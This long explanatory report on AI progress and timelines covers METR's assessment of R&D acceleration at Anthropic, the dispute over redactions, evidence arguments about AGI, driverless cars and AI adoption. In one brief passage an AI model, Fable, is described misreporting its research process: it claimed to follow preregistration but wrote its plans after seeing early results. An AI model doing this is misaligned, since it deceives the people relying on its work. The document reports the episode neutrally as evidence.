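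The survey's wording may also have encouraged low answers. Anthropic began by telling staff that it would use the survey to help decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level, and one heading referred to abilities "we don't expect to see". Five people at first gave answers other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted only those five to clarify their answers, then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. METR saw no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five hard to change their minds, but it had read only summaries of the conversations.

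METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It based this on its own tests and on months of use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. If METR had seen only Anthropic's report, it would probably have disagreed. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of this review but did not.

METR had much more access to private data when it reviewed the next report, from August 2026. Anthropic had written publicly that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version that METR read, which gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

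METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Nobody can measure the speed of research precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. The public wording matched Anthropic's best estimate, but it left out that the company thought it might already have passed the number that mattered for its own policy. Anthropic also sets that policy, and its *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes since the previous report.

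METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In September, between the August report and METR's review, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and, according to Mowshowitz, estimated in the model's safety document that the speed-up was at least 1.5 times. The true figure could have been 2 under that estimate, but a reader who saw only the minimum would probably have guessed lower.

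## What did outside researchers find inside Anthropic in 2026?

Outsiders can test only the models a company has released, while its own staff may already be working with stronger ones. A chart in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* marks separate dates for staff access to Claude Mythos Preview and its release. By October 2026 Anthropic had three more models that the public had not seen. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the code names outside researchers use for them. Training ended in July for Model 2, in August or September for Model 3, and in September or October for Model 4.

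A delay between training and release gives a false picture of the pace of progress when the length of the delay changes. If a company always waits four months, outsiders see everything four months late, including any speed-up. But if the delay grows from two months to six over a year, the released models advance by only eight months' worth of progress in twelve months, and the company seems to be moving at two-thirds of its real speed.

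The unseen models also matter most for detecting a recent change, because one extra point at the end of a short trend line can change its slope a lot. Mowshowitz writes that the released models alone are also consistent with Anthropic having made one leap with Mythos Preview and otherwise improved at its old rate. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic's document on Claude Haiku 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.7 times, and adding newer unreleased models raised it to 1.9.

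The gap in ability at any one moment may be small. dprkay (2026), a pseudonymous forum user, noticed in *dprkay's Shortform* that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 had the same dates as two released models and scored only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher on Anthropic's index. At the recent rate, that is about three weeks of progress. But a company can get more out of a model than its customers can. Peter Wildeford, quoted by Mowshowitz, guessed that AI companies run their models with something like 10,000 times as much compute as ordinary users do.

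### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, researchers from METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. They wanted to know whether the company was improving its models faster than before, how much of any change came from AI, and what might stop it. They published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November.

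Mowshowitz reprints a summary of what they saw. It includes:

- benchmark scores for unreleased models, with samples of the tasks;
- the growth of training compute in each area of the company's work;
- past gains in the efficiency of training and of running models;
- staff numbers, and records of which people had contributed to which advances;
- code output, spending on AI agents, and staff surveys about how much AI helped.

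They also held about 15 interviews. Two Anthropic researchers, who in METR's view knew more than anyone else there about measuring the speed-up, met with the team often, collected data and did some of the analysis. This must have made the data easier to understand, but it also meant that Anthropic employees helped assess their own company.

The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld information. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or its unreleased models. METR's figures for those models therefore depend on Anthropic's own test scores.

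Anthropic could also remove any non-public information from the published version. In return, METR could disclose the removals and say whether its findings depended on the removed information. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the researchers had found most informative.

The researchers had not expected a clear speed-up, because new ideas get harder to find and progress depends heavily on compute. They thought something else would have to grow remarkably fast to produce one. Ryan Greenblatt, who was not writing for METR, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 that year, according to Mowshowitz. These low expectations make it less likely that the team's result merely reflected what it expected to find.

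### How fast is Anthropic's index rising?

METR's main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the method, the AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to Anthropic. It also includes Epoch AI's public data, but few scores link the two sets, so nobody can directly compare an AECI score with a public one.

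To measure acceleration, an analyst fits one straight line to the scores before a chosen date and another to the scores after it, and compares their slopes:

acceleration = points per year after the date / points per year before it

METR estimated that the trend line rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It rose by about 29 points a year after that date, which implies about 15 a year before. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, quote METR as saying that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before it.

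Anthropic had calculated a factor of 1.9 in April, but that estimate depended heavily on Mythos Preview, its newest model at the time. The factor did not fall back towards 1 after six more months of models, as it should have if Mythos Preview had been a fluke.

Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. This range is wider than the confidence interval, which accounts for the scatter of the scores around the lines but not for doubts about whether the index measures the right thing. Most METR staff on the project accepted the judgement, but some disagreement remained.

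### Compute, and the 80%

Faster growth in training compute was the most obvious rival explanation for the acceleration. Anthropic doesn't publish its compute figures, so outsiders can only guess at them, as they did for Mythos Preview. METR had the figures and could check whether compute had grown faster after October 2025 than before. Growth at the same rate in both periods would explain why the models kept improving, but not why they began to improve faster. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, though readers can't repeat the comparison without the figures.

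The share of the current acceleration that METR attributes to AI is much less certain. Lorica reports METR's tentative estimate as about 80%. METR based this judgement on several kinds of evidence, and Chan and Huamani call its explanation a guess. Compute growth had been ruled out, so some other input had to explain the change, and Anthropic's use of AI had grown greatly. The interviews and surveys were also consistent with AI doubling the pace. Staff said AI mostly helped people with their research and made few contributions entirely on its own, although METR saw signs that this might soon change.

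The 80% is AI's share of the speedup, not of all Anthropic's progress. If progress is now twice as fast as before, AI would account for 80% of the increase, and without AI the company would be moving at 1.2 times its old rate. If the effects multiply instead of adding, the same split gives a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.74, for AI and 2^0.2, or about 1.15, for everything else.

Other causes probably mattered more at first. Mowshowitz quotes METR's view that they played a large role in late 2025, which fits Anthropic's statement that the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview came from human research. Hiring may be one of these causes. Of the 11 researchers METR quoted, dprkay counted two who mentioned it, one as the biggest factor and the other as one of the two biggest. Another researcher preferred an explanation unrelated to AI, but Anthropic redacted it, so outsiders can't judge how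 well METR dealt with what may be the main alternative.

### Other ways to draw the lines

Lorica reports that METR's estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. dprkay, who had access only to the published data, used Claude Opus 5.5 to redraw METR's chart with different lines, which provides a rough check.

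| Analysis | Acceleration | Time needed for two years of progress at the old rate |
|---|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 times | 13 months |
| Lowest result from other analyses of the benchmarks | 1.1 times | 22 months |
| Highest result from other analyses of the benchmarks | 2.9 times | 8 months |
| Other companies' models included | 1.4 times | 17 months |
| dprkay: a jump at Mythos Preview, then a new rate | 1.63 times | 15 months |
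| dprkay: the same, with the new rate starting ten weeks later | 1.69 times | 14 months |

No analysis in the table shows a slowdown, though the lowest result is close to no change. The six analyses share many of the same scores, so their agreement is weaker evidence than six independent measurements would be. If Anthropic's benchmarks exaggerate the ability of its newest models, every result in the table is too high.

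### A slow start, or catching up?

METR says its estimate of the acceleration may be too high, partly because an unusually low growth rate from 2023 to 2025 would make the recent rate look faster by comparison. If Anthropic's normal rate was 20 points a year instead of 15, the recent rate of 29 points would be an acceleration of only 1.45 times.

The choice of starting period also matters for the company's safety policy, whose baseline is the fastest sustained rate of progress before AI contributed much. The period METR used may not have been the fastest. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, nevertheless concluded from the assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic said in its filing for the planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

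Anthropic may also have been catching up with its rivals. A company that is behind can adopt methods that others have already shown to work. Suppose the leading companies improve by 15 points in a year, and a company that starts 7 points behind catches up in that time. It has gained 22 points, nearly 1.5 times as many as the leaders, although the frontier has moved no faster than before.

The estimate of 1.4 that includes other companies' models suggests that the industry has sped up too, but by less than Anthropic has. Some of the difference could come from Anthropic catching up, and some from it making better use of AI in its research. Its business has also grown unusually fast, which would have helped it to hire. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, put its revenue growth at about tenfold a year, compared with three- to fourfold for OpenAI. METR's conclusion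 is about Anthropic's own rate, which catching up does raise. The 1.4 is a better guide to how fast AI as a whole is advancing.

### One jump or a faster rate?

Mythos Preview scored so far above earlier models that the whole acceleration might seem to come from that one jump, because a line fitted across a jump is steeper than the true rate before or after it.

By a rough calculation, a jump could explain a bit more than a third of the extra progress. At the old rate, Anthropic would have gained about 15 points in the year from October 2025, but METR's line rises by 29, which is 14 more. Mythos Preview was about four months ahead of the old trend, which is equivalent to about 5 points. Without those 5 points, the gain would be 24, or 1.6 times the old rate. dprkay's more careful fit gives almost the same figure, 1.63. The models released or trained since Mythos Preview must have improved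 faster to account for the rest of the extra progress.

dprkay reads METR's assessment as ruling out a jump alone, but finds it hard to believe that there was no jump at all. Better methods should also have helped the much weaker Claude Opus 4.7, unless Anthropic trained it with unusually little compute. dprkay suggests that METR may have ruled out compute only as the cause of the faster rate. Mythos Preview could then still owe part of its lead to a larger training run.

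The timing is evidence against Mythos Preview itself having caused the acceleration. Researchers need time to learn how to use a stronger model, and the results of their work show up only in models trained later. A speed-up that began in October 2025 would have to come from earlier models or from something other than AI. dprkay guesses that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and reached 2 times only recently.

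dprkay found that the Opus models, taken on their own, had recently improved at about 35 points a year, faster than the larger Mythos models. That rate is probably a poor guide to the future, since the smaller models would soon overtake the larger ones if both rates continued. The Opus models more likely got a temporary boost, perhaps because Anthropic trained them on the output of Mythos models.

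### Tasks that are easy to score

The AECI measures performance on what METR calls "well-specified tasks", which a program or a language model can grade. These tasks are the easiest to train for, so the index may rise faster than the models' usefulness in other work. According to Chan and Huamani, METR acknowledged that it might be overstating the acceleration for this reason, and that the acceleration might not extend to "messy" tasks.

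METR therefore limited its conclusion to well-specified tasks, though it also noted that growth in the AECI has sometimes understated growth in what the models achieve in practice. For example, a small gain in reliability can let a company hand over a whole job where it previously had to check every step. But in its own tests later in November, METR found that models were still weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding, which is good reason to doubt that all of Anthropic's work with AI has sped up equally.

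### Twelve times as productive?

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees who used the company's strongest internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, on average, as they would be without AI. The Indian Express reports that this was double the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

METR considered the polls very weak evidence. According to Infobae, it pointed out that employees had put little effort into their answers, and that making individuals faster doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. The second point would hold even if every answer were accurate. Under Ryan Greenblatt's rough formula, if compute stays the same, making researchers 12 times as fast would make research only about 3.9 times as fast (12^0.55). Doubling the pace of research would require making them only about 3.5 times as fast.

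Overconfidence probably accounts for some of the remaining difference. The programmers in METR's 2025 experiment overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5, but dividing 12 by 1.5 still leaves 8. Either Anthropic's employees overestimated the benefit by much more, or they were answering a different question. People may compare how long a coding job takes with and without AI and forget about meetings, waiting for experiments and deciding what to do next.

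Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests a stricter way to ask the question. A fourfold gain means that Anthropic would be equally happy to give up AI entirely if its technical staff could instead do four hours' work in every hour, including their thinking and meetings. Redwood Research thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were that useful. By the same standard, a 12-fold gain would be worth as much as 12 hours' work in every hour, and many staff would presumably have given a lower number if they had been asked to accept that trade.

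None of this undermines METR's main estimate, which comes from the models' test scores. METR uses the polls only to estimate how much of the acceleration is due to AI, and that estimate would be less certain without them.

### What could slow it down?

METR saw no evidence that a shortage of ideas, data, training compute or compute for experiments would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It was not confident, because its understanding changed several times as Anthropic gave it more detailed information. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also redacted the analysis of the possible bottlenecks.

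Economists have often argued that faster researchers can't speed up AI progress much unless the computing power for experiments grows to match. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the assessment rules out the strongest versions of this view, because progress has already roughly doubled without hitting such a limit. It does not rule out a limit at three or four times the old pace, which he had always thought more plausible. Efficiency gains could also shrink if compute stopped growing, to the extent that they depend on larger training runs.

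The cost of running the AI could become a limit too. dprkay notes that AI spending by OpenAI's heaviest-using researchers doubled in about five weeks last summer, reaching $7,500 a day for a researcher at the 90th percentile. If the real cost to OpenAI is a tenth of that, three more doublings would raise it from $750 to $6,000 a day for each such researcher. Cheaper models and more careful use could delay the problem, but dprkay thinks the delay might be only a few months.

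### The dispute over redaction

METR admits that the published assessment does not let the public judge the evidence. Much of the evidence Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to fit it together. The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement more than METR thinks ideal for such an important question.

Sam McCandlish defended the redactions for Anthropic but accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. In the statement ETV Bharat reproduces, he added that helping other developers go faster would worsen the risks that worry METR. He thought Anthropic had made the right choice but said the company was still weighing the question. He also said that METR had been completely independent and that many of its conclusions matched his own.

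McCandlish's argument is strongest for technical details such as training methods. It is weaker for a general description of the non-AI cause that one researcher favoured, or for Anthropic's recent hiring rate. Rivals might learn something from these too, but readers need them to judge how much of the acceleration came from AI. Anthropic also had a financial interest in the outcome, since it was about to go public when the assessment appeared.

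Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions, but thought the study was worth accepting them. He also supported the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company for the full report. A subpoena would partly address McCandlish's concern, because members of Congress could read the evidence without publishing it for competitors. dprkay worried that METR's published chart presented the acceleration too strongly when readers could see so little of the data behind it.

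How far to trust METR's judgement depends partly on how independent it is of Anthropic. METR takes no payment from AI companies, and in August it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. It does need the companies' permission to do this kind of work, which gives it a reason to be tactful. But it still criticised Anthropic in public. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR wrote that the company's public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring."

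McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the speed of its progress "in the coming weeks", including where it stood against its safety policy. METR's assessment covers only Anthropic. In October METR also described three weeks of work on OpenAI's internal systems, but that study tested whether OpenAI could detect misbehaving AI agents and did not measure how much AI was speeding up research.

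## Do missing abilities and slow adoption show that advanced AI is far off?

People who doubt that AGI is near often point to things AI still can't do, or to how little it has changed ordinary work. Critics of GPT-3 cited questions it got wrong as evidence, but later models answered nearly all of them. A missing ability can still be good evidence that AGI is far off, provided it would probably have appeared by now if AGI were near.

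### When a missing ability is evidence

Bayes' rule also applies to things that haven't happened. Suppose someone gives a 30% probability to AGI arriving within three years. They think there would be an 80% chance that AI could already run a small business unaided if AGI were that close, and a 30% chance if it weren't. AI can't yet do this. The chance that it couldn't was 20% if AGI is near and 70% if it isn't, so their probability of AGI within three years falls from 30% to 11%.

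Now suppose the missing ability is one that developers would probably master last. The chance that it would have appeared already might be 5% if AGI is near and 1% if it isn't. Its absence then lowers the estimated probability that AGI is near only from 30% to 29%. A critic who says "AI can't do this, so AGI is far away" therefore also needs a reason to expect that ability to appear early.

Robots' failures at housework are evidence that AGI is far off if AGI is defined as being able to do physical jobs, but weak evidence if it only has to work at a computer.

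AI systems may also soon gain an ability they lack, so its absence doesn't prove a lasting barrier. Winograd schemas are questions that ask what a pronoun refers to when grammar alone doesn't settle it. When the best programs scored 50–60% on them, one of the AI researchers on Eliezer Yudkowsky's panel predicted that no program would score 80–90% within two years. The prediction held, but language models reached about 90% in 2019, within months of the two years ending.

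### The "fire alarm" argument

*There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) argues against waiting for a clear sign of AGI before working on its dangers. It starts with a 1968 experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. When students were alone, 75% responded, but nobody responded in five of the eight groups of three.

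Yudkowsky thinks that people in groups stay put because they are afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so leaving is no longer embarrassing. He argues that nothing will do this for AGI, and gives five reasons against waiting:

1. A distant event can still need preparation now. He credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the comparison that if aliens were going to land in thirty years, people would start preparing today.
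2. Inventions often seem decades away shortly before they arrive. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, and he and his brother flew in 1903. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction. He oversaw the first one three years later.
3. The people who know most determine when an invention arrives. Everyone else knows less and will think it is further away.
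4. Tools improve. Yudkowsky estimated that one graduate student could do in a week anything that the whole field could do with neural networks five years earlier. The difficulty of today's research is therefore a poor guide to the future.
5. Most people who say AGI is far off have no worked-out model of progress. In one survey, researchers put a 50% chance of machines being able to do every job 121 years away. Others, asked about every task instead of every job, said 44 years.

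The first reason is not evidence about when AGI will arrive, since preparation could be worthwhile even if AGI were a century away. The survey in the fifth reason is weaker evidence of careless thinking than it looks, because researchers in the 121-year group had first given dates for several particular occupations and may have felt obliged to give a later date for "every job". The third reason has become stronger since 2017, because AI companies now publish less about their methods and do not release some of their best models.

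The examples in the second reason are both inventions that soon arrived, but fusion power has seemed decades away for more than half a century. How much weight experts' doubts deserve depends on how often they say "decades away" when an invention is close and when it is decades off. If they say it 60% of the time when an invention is five years off and 95% of the time when it is decades off, hearing it should lower the estimated chance of early arrival from 30% to 21%. One commenter, who expected AGI later than Yudkowsky did, made the same point, that absence of evidence is still weak evidence.

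Taken to its limit, Yudkowsky's argument implies that almost nothing could support long timelines. If no event short of AGI would show that AGI is near, then the absence of such events can't show that it is far away. Everyone would have to keep their initial estimate, and short timelines would be equally impossible to support.

Yudkowsky's central claim was only that there would be no sign of approaching AGI that everyone accepted. He agreed that there could be signs, and thought AlphaGo might be one. But he also expected people to know about as little as they did in 2017 until very near the end, and the objection does apply to that. He imagined sceptics in the last years before AGI pointing out that no AI could write a computer science paper or hold a truly sensible conversation. Language models now converse well and write papers, although reviewers rejected the two from the Princeton study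 of AI agents. Sceptics have had to point to other missing abilities, so the evidence has changed even though people still disagree about what it means.

Grace (2021) doubts that people need an alarm. She describes a rerun of the smoke experiment in which a fire alarm was ringing and people in a group still stayed in the room. She thinks concern about a danger usually grows as evidence accumulates, people discuss it and a few are willing to look silly. She agrees that embarrassment makes the public react too slowly, but thinks people can correct for it without waiting for one decisive event.

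### Driverless cars: from a demonstration to a reliable service

Driverless cars show how misleading both a demonstration and the absence of a product can be. Google began its project in 2009. By October 2010 its cars had driven 140,000 miles, mostly on California roads, with a person at the wheel who occasionally took over. Companies soon began predicting when driverless cars would be available.

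| Date of promise | Promise | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Sergey Brin, Google: ordinary people will experience driverless cars within five years | selected members of the public rode from 2017 with a driver at the wheel; anyone in part of the Phoenix area could ride without one from 2020 |
| 2016 | Elon Musk, Tesla: a car will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Tesla did not make the trip by then |
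| 2019 | Musk: over a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Tesla's robotaxi service opened in 2025, with an employee in each car |
| July 2025 | Musk: owners in some areas will be able to use their Teslas unsupervised by the end of 2025 | in October 2026 Tesla gave a new date, the second quarter of 2027 |

The 140,000 miles that Google's self-driving cars covered early on were too few to show that the cars were safe. In the United States, about one person dies for every 80 million miles of driving. A car as safe as a human driver would have had a 99.8% chance of covering 140,000 miles without a death. A car ten times as dangerous would have had a 98.3% chance, even with nobody ready to take over. The likelihood ratio is therefore very close to 1. A fleet would have to cover about 240 million miles without a death to give 95% confidence that it was at least as good as human drivers at avoiding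 deaths.

Google's project, now called Waymo, did not drive that far without a person at the wheel until 2026. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports 271.3 million such miles by the end of June. Waymo counted 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Over the full distance, those rates amount to about 180 crashes instead of about 1,020. Waymo made the comparison itself, but a difference that large is unlikely to be chance.

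But the cars still fail in situations that people handle easily. On 5 November 2026, three of them drove into a construction zone on a Californian freeway. The next day, another tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. The state called Waymo's freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety" and banned it, according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026). The company then stopped freeway rides in all five areas that had them, but kept operating on city streets.

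Waymo had already tried to fix the problem. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* reports that the company paused freeway rides in May after similar incidents, recalled 3,800 vehicles in June and resumed the rides in July. A low average crash rate can hide a failure like this because construction zones make up such a small share of total mileage.

Tesla is at an earlier stage than Waymo. By October 2026 its robotaxis had covered nearly 2 million miles without supervision, less than 1% of Waymo's total. They operated in parts of six metropolitan areas and mostly avoided highways, according to UA.News' *Tesla names Q2 2027 timeline for unsupervised FSD in US*. In the San Francisco Bay Area they still had safety drivers. Tesla has since opened public rides in Dallas in the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. It had opened them in Austin in September.

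Tesla also narrowed its promise for customers' cars when it set the new date. Clubic's *Tesla repousse la conduite autonome non supervisée à 2027* explains that owners will be able to lend their cars to Tesla's robotaxi network, and that the cars will drive unsupervised only where that network operates. A record of the dates alone would show a delay of about a year and a half but not the narrower promise.

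### From a reliable service to a common one

About ten years passed between Google's first long road tests and a driverless service that the public could use. The service then took more years to spread, for different reasons. Waymo had to buy cars, map cities, get permits and find customers. UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* reports that Waymo's paid rides grew from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 in 2026, a tenfold increase in about two years. But Waymo's 50 million miles a quarter still amount to less than 0.01% of the more than three trillion miles Americans drive each year.

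The number of cars can be misleading too. In November 2026 a Texas register listed 1,507 driverless vehicles for Tesla and 1,321 for Waymo, but Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026) points out that a registered car isn't necessarily carrying riders. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found that nearly half of the miles Waymo drove in California were without a passenger. Empty miles affect how fast the service grows, but they are weak evidence of how well the cars drive.

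A forecaster who watched Google's cars in 2010 and expected driverless taxis within a few years would have been wrong by most of a decade. But if the same forecaster had seen no driverless taxis in 2019 and decided the technology had failed, that conclusion would have been wrong within a year. The rarity of driverless taxis today is evidence about how fast they spread, but only weak evidence about whether a computer can drive.

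The first delay may be shorter for AI that works at a computer, because a programmer can test an agent's code and discard it if it fails, while a car can't undo a crash. Jobs where mistakes are dangerous or hard to notice are more like driving. One example is choosing a patient's treatment, which Watson never did reliably.

### What the strongest models still do badly

Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, tested Claude Fable 5.2 for his newsletter One Useful Thing in November 2026. He asked it to launch a business that would make him at least $20,000 a year for no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. It considered 22 ideas and chose a service that would tell equipment sellers which parks and water projects local governments were planning. It read public agendas from 201 cities and counties to make the first issues. Mollick said he would have been impressed if a team of business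 students had done this work in a semester. He stopped before any customers paid because he worried that the service would take their money and not deliver, so his test can't show whether Fable can run a business.

Other projects showed weaknesses more directly. Mollick asked Fable for an enjoyable website based on a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but dull, and the next included a childish game about ringing bells. Fable fixed each problem within minutes of being told about it, but had not noticed any of them itself.

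Fable also wrote an economics paper, which estimated that new company registrations in Colorado rose about 17% when the state cut its fee from $50 to $1. Mollick thought the design was clever and better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students. But the paper ran to 182 pages, because Fable answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything. Mollick had told it to preregister the study, which means publishing the methods before seeing the results, but Fable never published its plans and wrote some of them after it had early results.

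Users of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reported a similar mixture. Mowshowitz summarised it as very high intelligence with very low wisdom. One user said Astra had finished a mathematics project that they had worked on for two months with Claude Opus 5.5. But at the media company Every, nobody who tried Astra for their usual work switched back to it. The staff found its writing worse than before and said it stopped too soon when building complete programs. These users chose to share their opinions, so their reports can't show how common the problems are.

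Many users complained that Astra misunderstood what they wanted, even though it scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's harness and 70.3% with the standard one. Players of ARC-AGI-3's games have to work out the goal without instructions, but they can infer it from clear results, such as reaching the next level. Working out what a user wants can be harder, because a person who asks for a good website may know what they want only when they see it.

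Both models seem weak at judging what would satisfy someone and when the work is finished. That could be strong evidence against AGI in the next year or two if good judgement takes a long time to develop. It would be much weaker evidence if companies have put more effort into tasks that a computer can score. Sam Altman said OpenAI would give priority to making its next models nicer to work with. If several releases bring little improvement despite that effort, it will become more likely that good judgement takes a long time to develop.

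Lists of weaknesses also go out of date quickly. If time horizons double every four months, a study that appears a year after its tests describes models with about an eighth of the current horizon. Late in 2025, sceptics were still citing METR's finding that AI slowed programmers down, although the programmers had used models from early that year. Careful research takes time, but a critic can still name the model tested and rerun the quickest tests on a current one.

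### Revenue, adoption and useful output

If AI is becoming much more useful, customers should be paying more for it. Todd calls revenue his favourite "benchmark" because it is the hardest to game. He calculated that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing at a rate of 8-fold a year.

This apparent acceleration could come from a faster-growing company becoming a larger part of the total. Suppose one company has revenue of 9 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another has revenue of 1 and grows 10-fold. Their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, although neither company has sped up. Todd thought something like this was happening as Anthropic caught up with OpenAI. He suggested watching whether Anthropic's growth slowed once it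 could no longer win so many customers from rivals.

Surveys of businesses show much slower change. The share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to Census Bureau data in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis (August 2026). McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 40% of companies with over $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

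These findings are compatible with fast-growing revenue. In the Census figure, a firm with one occasional user counts the same as one that has handed most of its programming to agents. At Todd's 8-fold annual rate, revenue would quadruple in eight months, so most of the growth would have to come from existing customers spending more or from customers outside the survey. Similarly, a company whose gain rises from 1% of profit to 10% answers "yes" to McKinsey both times. Still, if AI were already transforming most businesses, more of them would probably have noticed some effect on profit.

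*AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (MIT Sloan, September 2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. The formula that Thomas Kwa used for Anthropic's researchers can explain the first two numbers. If releases depend on code and on other work that hasn't increased, 180% more code produces 30% more releases when code's share, *a*, is about a quarter (2.8^0.25 ≈ 1.3). The rest would be work such as deciding what to build, testing and reviewing. Some of the extra code may also be worthless.

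The finding is good evidence that AI has not made software companies nearly three times as productive. It is weaker evidence about future models, because better ones could take over the testing and reviewing too.

### AI as a "normal technology"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, would expect these results. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity, which they consider a normal technology even though it changed almost everything. They argue that inventing better AI methods, developing products, adopting those products, and reorganising work around them each happen at their own pace. Factory owners gained little from electric motors for decades, until they redesigned their buildings and their workers' jobs around the motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy too, with the slowest change where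 mistakes are dangerous.

The main reply is that AI companies' staff can use a new model before its release, without waiting for a sales contract or a regulator's approval, and a failed experiment usually wastes only time and computing power. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, models could improve very quickly while most other businesses barely change. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that this has begun, since the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before while adoption by US firms rose by a few percentage points. The Census figure would look much the same whether or not research inside AI companies was speeding up, so it is weak evidence about when AGI will be possible.

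The reply addresses the slow spread of AI, but not the delay before it becomes reliable. OpenAI's own researchers still had to help agents with many tasks that take a few hours. AI companies also need revenue from outside customers to pay for computing power, so slow adoption could eventually slow their research. However, customers' spending was growing faster each year up to early 2026, when Todd made his calculation.

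## Why do forecasters draw different dates from the same systems?

In August 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt cut his estimate of the chance that AI would soon automate AI research. In November 2026, after METR's assessment of Anthropic, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario moved its dates years earlier. Other forecasters know about the same systems and still expect AGI in the 2030s, the 2040s or later. Many of them have published their definitions and reasons, so readers can find out where they disagree.

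### What Greenblatt expected from 2025

Greenblatt had argued that progress in 2025 might be very fast, especially on programming tasks that a computer can check, and had picked the release of GPT-5 as a good time to reassess. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) describes what he thought very fast progress might have looked like by August 2025. The best model would have had a 50% time horizon of eight hours, a nearly perfect score on SWE-bench Verified, and 75–80% on Cybench, a test of hacking skills.

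GPT-5's horizon was about three hours. Horizons had doubled roughly every 135 days in 2025, faster than every 185 days in 2024 and every 210 days over the longer run. Even at the 2025 rate, models would have needed about six more months to reach eight hours.

Greenblatt lowered his probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, but his probability for the start of 2033 only from 50% to 45%. By Bayes' rule, the change for 2029 means that he considered the year's results about half as likely if full automation was less than four years away as if it wasn't. If he had given the eight-hour horizon a 20% chance, the drop to 15% also implies that reaching it should have raised his probability for 2029 from 25% to 65%.

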